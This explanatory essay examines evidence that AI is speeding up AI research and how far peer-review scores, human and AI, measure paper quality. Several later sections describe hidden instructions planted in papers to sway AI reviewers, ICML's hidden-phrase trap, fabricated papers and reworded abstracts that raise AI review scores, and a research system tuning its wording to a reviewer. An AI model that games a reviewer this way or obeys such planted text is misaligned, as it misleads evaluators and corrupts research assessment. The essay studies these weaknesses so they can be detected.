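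Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. Agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours adds three agent-workdays to that total, whether or not the agents find anything useful. As eWeek notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

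Researchers also contributed code faster and ran more experiments. The number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which alone would have let people run more experiments.

The measure closest to research ability is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on some of the longer tasks. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include much of the open-ended work.

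Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours. This evidence is indirect, but it is more persuasive than the usage figures. It suggests that agents saved researchers with a broken experiment from having to wait for a colleague.

People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth following up, and make the final decisions on scaling or releasing a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

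OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time. If coding takes half the time on a project and agents make the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the project's speed. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall speed-up but reports that many of its staff think agents are making a meaningful difference.

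### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Two months later, an outside group, METR, published such a figure for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but the team did not try out those models.

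METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

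A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace rose to 1.3 times the old rate, the same share would mean AI added about a quarter of the old rate.

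METR had no comparison group of similar researchers working without AI, so it compared Anthropic with its own past. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would therefore make the later speed-up look larger than it was. A study of programmers shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after AI agents arrived in their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers whose projects had no agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

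Readers also can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

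In late November the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the missing material. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. METR took no payment from Anthropic and could disclose where redactions affected its findings, so its conclusions deserve more trust than a company's account of itself, but outsiders still have to trust METR on the central judgment.

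### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold for AI-driven progress in its safety policy is easily mistaken for a measurement. The policy requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the baseline pace, or two years' progress in one. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the change.

On November 10, 2026, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research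 is heading.

A safety policy has good reason to take expected progress into account, because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, and waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But a forecast is weak evidence of what AI systems can already do, and Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models.

The observed acceleration was close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not.

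### How fast researchers feel

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. According to Brinsa, they estimated on average in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra thinks a twelvefold speed-up for researchers and a twofold speed-up in progress could both be right. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

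Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power)

With no extra computing power, tripling the pace of research takes 3² = 9 times the labor. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

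The result is close to what staff reported, but it depends heavily on the square root. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the pace would take about 5 times the labor, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take about 39 times. The match with the Slack polls could therefore be a coincidence.

In July, METR (2026) had used the same kind of model to estimate how an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would affect researchers' total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This exceeds the twofold limit in the earlier coding example because in this model extra code can make up for other work. For instance, a researcher might test five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which may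 overstate the gain if agents write longer programs for the same job.

People also seem to gain more speed than value from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI made them a median of 3 times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if AI leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR had doubts about these answers too, and had earlier criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a risk report. METR (2026) cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

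### Controlled trials

A randomized trial provides the comparison group that the company studies lack. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports one of the few trials with researchers. The company recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

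The extra projects may still become papers, since six months is short for a social science project. The difference in AI use between the groups was also modest, because many people in the control group used AI anyway. Of those given Claude Code, 42 percent used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. A trial with a larger difference in AI use might have found a larger effect.

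Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than people who had not adopted agents, and an automated grader gave their work higher marks. The agents may not have caused the higher output, since productive researchers may take up new tools sooner. The randomized comparison avoids that problem, and it found no increase in papers.

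Software developers have taken part in more trials. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had forecast that AI would make them 20 to 24 percent faster (*From Determinism to Delegation*, 2026). Instead, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

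A second trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the 10 returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If AI halved the time for some tasks and made no difference to the rest, and developers held back all the tasks it helped with, the trial would show no benefit. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI becomes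 more useful.

Trials inside companies can avoid some of these problems by assigning AI access by person instead of by task. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent. Less experienced developers gained more. But other field trials found no significant change in how much code developers added to their projects, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

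Finishing more tasks may also leave people with a poorer grasp of their own work. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* also cites a 2026 experiment with 69 students, researchers and developers, in which AI more than doubled how much of a task the typical participant completed. But participants' median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. A researcher who doesn't fully understand the code is less likely to notice that an experiment tested the wrong thing.

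Time saved on writing code can also be lost to checking it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times to compare early adopters with firms that had not yet started. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision. A research group could face the same bottleneck if agents produce results faster than its members can check them.

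### Citations, reuse and replication

Researchers have long relied on a slower form of the same test. If other people cite a paper, build on its method or replicate its results, the paper has probably contributed to research progress.

Citations take years to build up, because other researchers have to read the paper, do their own work and publish it. Some important papers go almost unnoticed for a decade or more. AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time a paper had built up citations, people would usually have long since stopped using the system being evaluated.

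Cheap papers also make the counts easier to distort. At $9 each, 100 papers would cost $900. If each one cited all the papers before it, they would produce 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 citations, at about 18 cents each. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé did something similar in 2010, when he used a program that generates nonsense papers to invent a researcher called Ike Antkare. About a hundred fake papers citing one another were enough to rank Antkare among the world's most cited scientists in a tool that used Google Scholar data.

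Citation counts can rise without any cheating. If the number of papers doubles and reference lists stay the same length, the number of citations doubles too. Comparing each paper with others from the same field and year corrects for this inflation. But if AI systems keep citing the same few easy-to-find papers, those papers will still look more important than they are.

Reuse is better evidence than a citation, because someone who builds on a method soon finds out whether it works. Replication is even better for checking whether a result is true, and Zong and Zhang put both near the top of their scale of checks. But other researchers choose what to reuse or replicate, and they rarely spend weeks on a paper that looks unimportant. They would therefore never reuse or replicate most papers from an automated research system.

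## How much a review score says about a paper

A review score is often the only judgment anyone has of a typical AI-written paper. Having two groups review the same paper, as NeurIPS has done twice, is one way to test how informative the score is.

### Two committees for the same papers

The program chairs for 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, ran the first experiment on about a tenth of that year's submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version run in 2021. The 2021 chairs picked a tenth of the papers at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them into two committees. Neither committee knew about the other, but the submitting authors knew about both and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

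In 2021 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Leike cites this experiment for its 77 percent agreement. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 percent. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent, so decisions had not become noticeably more random while the conference grew more than fivefold.

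Most of the committees' agreement was on papers that neither accepted. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, so reviewing the papers again with a new committee would have replaced about half of the program. The committees agreed least about which papers to pick for talks or spotlights. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

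The two committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. If one committee scored a paper one standard deviation above the mean, the other would typically score it 0.58 standard deviations above. Discussion within each committee hardly changed the correlation, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after.

The chairs later showed some of the area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline. In 45 percent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. More worryingly, some of the splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores.

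Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of a score is personal opinion. They divided each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores came from opinions other reviewers did not share.

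The true share may be higher. Averaging three reviewers divides the variance of their personal opinions by three, so under this model two committees' averages should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation at NeurIPS 2014 was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influence one another. At ICLR 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors' replies and the discussion. Some of this increase may come from reviewers correcting mistakes, but the NeurIPS result suggests that reviewers can come to agree with one another without agreeing any more with another committee.

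### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear, at 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

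The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. If scores and citations correlated at 0.2 across all submissions, the correlation among the top-scoring quarter would be only about 0.1, which is within the margin of error of what they found. Citations are also a poor measure of merit. Still, a high score at a good conference appears to help little in predicting which accepted papers other researchers will use.

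Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, which was stronger than the correlation for their scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this reflects clear writing, which makes a paper easier to review and to cite.

### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, which combines five reviews into one decision, let Yamada and colleagues score many more papers than people could read. They tested it on ICLR papers whose decisions were already public. The model's training data might include some of the older decisions, so the fairest test uses papers from 2025, after that data ended.

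On those papers, its balanced accuracy was 66 percent, the same as the human figure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that an assessor also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

| | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers it also rejected | 83% | 48% |
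| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The averages are equal because the two assessors make opposite mistakes. The human committee was strict, while the automated reviewer was lenient, accepting about two-thirds of the test papers when ICLR had accepted only 44 percent.

Testing whether a system's papers meet a standard requires an assessor that rejects papers below it, especially if most of the papers are bad. A stricter threshold would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. A lenient reviewer can still be useful to someone who wants to find every promising idea in a pile.

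The figures in the human column match the NeurIPS 2021 counts if the first committee's decisions are treated as correct. Excluding withdrawn papers, the first committee accepted 206 papers, and the second rejected 107 of them (52 percent). The first committee rejected 558 papers, and the second accepted 96 of them (17 percent). The two columns come from different conferences, so "on par with human reviewers" is only a rough comparison.

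Yamada and colleagues then used the automated reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models. Papers by newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. They concluded that paper quality is improving with the models and that recent papers are close to the borderline for a workshop.

Leniency alone can't explain the trend, because a reviewer that is equally lenient with every paper would raise all the scores by the same amount. Something in the manuscripts improved, but the reviewer could not see the code, so it may have been the research, the writing or both. In ResearchArena, most of Claude Code's lead over Codex disappeared when the reviewers could see the artifacts. The claim that recent papers are close to the borderline is weaker than the trend, because it depends on the automated reviewer's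 threshold, which is low. Each model's average also came from only three or six papers. Auditing a few old and new papers, together with their code, would show how much of the improvement was in the research.

### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

To check the automated reviewer they used in ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 200 papers from ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. It gave the accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The human reviewers' averages for the same papers were 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52.

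Scores within each group varied by much more than a quarter of a point, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.75. If the scores followed a roughly normal distribution, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60 percent of the time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because ICLR had used the human scores to make the decisions. Scores from people who had no part in the decisions would show a smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues classified each of the tool's reviews as an accept or a reject. By that measure, the tool accepted 76 percent of the papers ICLR accepted and 52 percent of those it rejected. That is a balanced accuracy of 62 percent, not far below the figure for a second NeurIPS committee. The tool's developers report a correlation of 0.42 between its scores and those of one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two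 humans (cited in Guo 2026, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*).

The tool may therefore rank papers about as well as a single person does while giving scores in a narrow range. Other models also use a narrow range. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a gap of 0.87 points for GPT-5 on ICLR papers, compared with 1.53 for humans, and almost no gap for two open models, Llama and Qwen.

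### Rankings and thresholds

Guo's study is the most recent test of how well AI reviewers rank papers. Twenty models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions, so they could not have memorized the outcomes. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings correlated at 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer's scores correlated at 0.23 with the same average. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero, but the model was probably at least as good as one human reviewer.

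The accept/reject decisions were much less stable. In a test on 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6, released in February 2026, and version 5.5, released in September. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73 even though their acceptance rates were 44 points apart. Telling both versions that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted did not close the gap. Anyone who tracks a research system's scores over time therefore has to keep using the same reviewer version or rescore the old papers with the new one.

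Models from different companies differ just as much. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four AI reviewers rated at least 80 percent of the same 150 papers a weak accept or better, while the other two gave 7 to 17 percent that rating. A developer could therefore get a high or low acceptance rate by choosing the reviewer. The six also differed on which papers were better, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66.

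*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four models on 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of them and another for all of them. When researchers planted a serious flaw in each article, the models found it 17 to 60.5 percent of the time. The planted flaws are the better test because the researchers knew they were there, whereas even an article in a leading journal may well deserve major revision.

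### Repeated and combined reviews

The same model can also score a paper differently from one run to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a test of this that a University of Auckland team published in October 2026. The team collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30 percent.

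The differences were small, though Voss presents them as a serious failure. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5 to 100 percent of the papers. But a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would be perfectly repeatable and no help in telling good papers from bad ones. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to this in Guo's main sample, where it rated 23 of 24 papers a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. It also gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences.

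Averaging several runs removes some random variation, which is one reason to use five reviews, as The AI Scientist does. It can't remove errors that every run shares. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that averaging helped GPT-4o-mini, an older model, rank papers somewhat better but didn't correct its tendency to reject too few.

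Averaging scores from different AI models helps less than the number of models suggests, because their errors are correlated. If n equally accurate reviewers make errors that correlate at r with one another, their average score is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.6. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found a similar loss on 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Eight AI reviewers from different model families together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Together, they also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

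An AI review can still be a good piece of writing. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure tried. Authors may get more useful comments from such a review than from a tired volunteer. But errors in a review matter more when someone uses its score to measure a research system, because an author can ignore a bad comment and the person measuring the system has only the score.

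Nearly all this evidence comes from machine learning. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in economics and related fields, began a comparison in social science. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a plan to have GPT-5 Pro rate 59 papers that Unjournal experts have already evaluated, with separate ratings for criteria such as methods and strength of evidence. A later phase will use papers whose human evaluations are not yet public, so the model cannot have memorized them. The October 2025 description includes no results.

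### Who writes the reviews

The argument for blind peer review assumes that people do the reviewing. Pangram, the company whose detector NeurIPS used on position papers, analyzed the reviews for ICLR 2026. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Pangram's estimate that 15,899 of them, or 21 percent, were fully written by AI and that more than half showed some AI involvement. The estimate depends on a detector, which can't show who chose the score. Some of these reviewers may have read the paper, made up their own minds and had a model write the text.

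The ICLR chairs ran two AI-text detectors of their own on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. They left the area chairs to judge the quality of the flagged reviews.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap used by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that gives much stronger evidence. For 2026, some ICML reviewers could not use language models at all, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Each paper under the ban contained hidden instructions for any AI system reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

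The trap caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. It flagged about 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, which is a minimum because it only worked if a reviewer gave the file to a model and left the phrases in the review. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. The AI detector Pangram classified only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, although it can mistake a polished human review for an AI one.

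Kim and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment on papers whose authors accepted either policy, moving 1,686 to the ban and leaving 15,191 under the looser rules. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the looser rules. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

Because many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment compared less AI use with more, rather than AI reviews with human ones. Pangram estimated that 59 percent of the reviews in the first group and 37 percent in the second were human-written. Based on the published figures, the groups' average scores probably differed by no more than about 0.05 points. Dividing 0.05 by the 22-percentage-point gap in human-written reviews gives a little under a quarter of a point. If the policies affected scores only through AI use, reviews with AI involvement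 were on average at most about that much more generous than human-written ones.

The equal averages suggest that the reviewers weren't too lenient, but not that they favored the right papers, because a reviewer who gave out typical scores at random would leave the average unchanged.

### What passing human review means now

Even without AI, acceptance at a large conference has become weaker evidence that a paper is good. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to ICLR's first-round ratings and simulated each year's decisions. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. In the simulations, the chance that a paper in the top tenth would be rejected rose from 13 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2027. Over the same period, the share of accepted papers that a second round with new reviewers would also have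 accepted fell from 56 percent to 47 percent.

"Top tenth" here means the papers that many reviewers would rate highest on average, which may not be the most reliable. The simulations also leave out the discussion stage. But *The Review Lottery* (2026), which also estimates noise from ICLR scores, arrives at a level of disagreement close to what NeurIPS measured in 2021, so the general approach seems sound.

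Between 2023 and 2025, fewer papers got clearly high ratings, which left more close to the threshold, but reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Most of the drop from 2026 to 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

Because some reviews are written by AI, a developer whose paper passes can no longer assume that every score came from a person. If 21 percent of reviews are fully AI-generated and spread evenly across papers, a paper with four reviews has about a 61 percent chance of getting at least one. It would be very rare for all four to be AI-generated, and an area chair still makes the decision, so most accepted papers have had some human judgment. But if several of a paper's reviews came from AI systems, they may all miss the same flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that authors can learn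 what AI reviewers score highly, so tests on ordinary papers may overstate how reliable these reviewers are.

Acceptances from 2021 and 2027 are therefore different kinds of evidence, even at the same conference. A developer who wants to claim that a paper passed human review could ask the venue to recruit reviewers who agree to judge the paper themselves, and report how many did. ICML's experience suggests that a rule against using AI would not be enough.

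## Telling real quality from exploited weaknesses in review

A noisy reviewer scores some papers too high and others too low. Over many papers these errors partly cancel out, unless the system writing the papers learns what raises a score.

A review score depends on merit (how valid, new, important and honestly reported the work is) and on presentation:

score = merit + effect of presentation + chance

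A review loophole is a change to a paper, or to how someone submits papers, that raises the score or the chance of acceptance while merit stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, give a formal version. Let V(x) be the judgment that careful experts would reach on paper x, and f(x) the score from an AI reviewer. A new version x′ exploits a loophole if

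|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε and f(x′) is much larger than f(x)

where ε is a small allowance for disagreement among experts.

If reviewers marked down a sound paper because they couldn't follow it, a clearer version deserves a higher score. But Wang and colleagues caution that when a score rises and the content stays the same, we learn only that the reviewer is sensitive to wording. The new version may be clearer, or it may be misleading. Making the same kind of change to weak papers would help to tell which, because clearer writing should make their faults easier to see, while misleading writing would raise their scores too.

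A system can exploit a reviewer's weaknesses without intending to deceive. Suppose it sends a draft to an automated reviewer, revises it, and keeps each revision that raises the score. An experiment that settles a real doubt and a bolder abstract count equally if each adds half a point. But the experiment may take a day of computing and can fail, while the system can try dozens of abstracts in an hour. After many rounds, most of the changes it has kept may be to the wording.

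An AI system may also benefit from reviewers' weaknesses without revising anything. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers favored AI-written papers over human ones. The researchers manually compared the pairs with the largest gaps and concluded that differences in quality did not explain the preference.

### Fabricated papers and reworded abstracts

In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics with invented results and no research behind them, and three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. Each batch of papers used a different kind of misleading presentation, such as exaggerated improvements or selective comparisons. GPT-5 never saw the reviews, so it could not adapt to them.

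To set a realistic acceptance threshold, the researchers had the same model reviewers score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. A threshold of 7 came closest to the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 percent. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 67 percent of the fabricated papers with exaggerated improvements, about twice the rate for real submissions, and 32 percent of those with selective comparisons. The study's headline figure of 82 percent for exaggerated improvements comes from a looser threshold of 6.67. The two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer, because each paper's score is the average of three whole-number scores.

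At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 40 percent or so of the papers with exaggerated improvements, and nearly all of these concerns came from o3. But o3 gave a third of the papers it flagged a score high enough for acceptance. The reviewers raised more concerns when Jiang and colleagues told them to check for fabrication, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. With these instructions, o3 flagged 82 percent of fabricated papers and 45 percent of real ones.

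The reviewers saw only the manuscripts, and a large improvement, if real, is a good reason to accept a paper. The study included no human reviewers, who might have believed the same papers. It is therefore strong evidence that a high score from these models doesn't show that any research took place, but weaker evidence of a fault that only AI reviewers have.

Li and colleagues changed only each paper's abstract, which is about 3.5 percent of the text. Their main sample was 80 rejected conference papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half AI-written. A language model produced new abstracts and kept the ones that an AI reviewer scored highest. Some preserved the original meaning, some summarized the paper from scratch, and some exaggerated its claims. For each paper, the team then compared eight reviews of the version with the old abstract to eight reviews of the version with the new one.

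For about 38 percent of the papers, at least one kind of rewrite produced a statistically significant rise. Some of these rises were probably luck. With three attempts per paper and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, about 14 percent of papers would show a significant rise even if wording made no difference.

Successful rewrites raised scores by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If the other rewrites had no effect, the average rise across all papers would be about half a point for Gemini. The method worked less well on 20 articles from the journal Nature Communications. It succeeded on four with Gemini and one with GPT 5.4 Mini, and chance alone would produce about one.

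Clearer writing probably doesn't explain the higher scores. The AI reviewers raised their soundness and contribution scores more than their presentation scores, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The new abstracts were also no more fluent by a standard measure. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a similar test and had people confirm that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Scores still rose, with three AI reviewers and papers from five conferences.

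Abstracts tuned to one model also raised scores from other models, including some from a different company, though less often. A reviewer the system has never encountered can therefore share weaknesses with the one its work was tuned to.

Some authors have already tried to influence AI reviewers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a report that papers at ICML 2025 contained hidden instructions to give favorable scores. Conferences can ban hidden instructions and search for them, but an abstract reworded to sway an AI reviewer looks like ordinary editing.

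### Flooding a conference with weak papers

A submission strategy can also exploit a loophole. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which someone submits masses of AI-written papers that they expect reviewers to reject. If the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, it will then accept a larger share of the other papers, which include the few the schemer cares about.

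Let α be the fixed acceptance rate, N_h the number of ordinary papers and N_a the number of junk papers. If reviewers reject all the junk, then

acceptance rate for ordinary papers = α × (1 + N_a / N_h)

A conference that accepts a fixed 25 percent of submissions will accept 2,500 of 10,000 ordinary papers. If someone submits 2,000 junk papers as well and reviewers reject them all, the conference will accept 3,000 ordinary papers, raising their acceptance rate to 30 percent.

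This works only if the conference keeps its acceptance rate fixed. Shan and colleagues point out that NeurIPS's rate averaged 25.5 percent from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a point, while submissions grew quickly. But a stable rate could also mean the new papers were about as good as the old ones. ICLR's rate averaged 31 percent over the same years but was only about 27 percent in 2026, when submissions jumped. The two ICLR figures may count withdrawn papers differently, but they suggest a conference won't always lower its standards to keep its rate steady.

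The scheme is also a poor bargain for most authors. At $9 each, 2,000 papers cost $18,000, and the extra 5 percentage points go to every ordinary paper, including rivals' papers. A group with 100 papers of its own would gain about five acceptances, at $3,600 each. Limits on submissions per author would make the scheme harder. Shan and colleagues present it as a potential threat, not something they have observed.

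Denominator gaming, or submitting weak papers to raise the acceptance rate for the rest, would hardly distort an honest test of an automated research system. Suppose a conference accepts 25 percent of its submissions, and a developer adds 100 weak papers to 20,000 others. If all the weak papers were rejected, the acceptance rate for the others would rise only to about 25.1 percent. Revising papers to raise their scores from an automated reviewer could distort the test much more.

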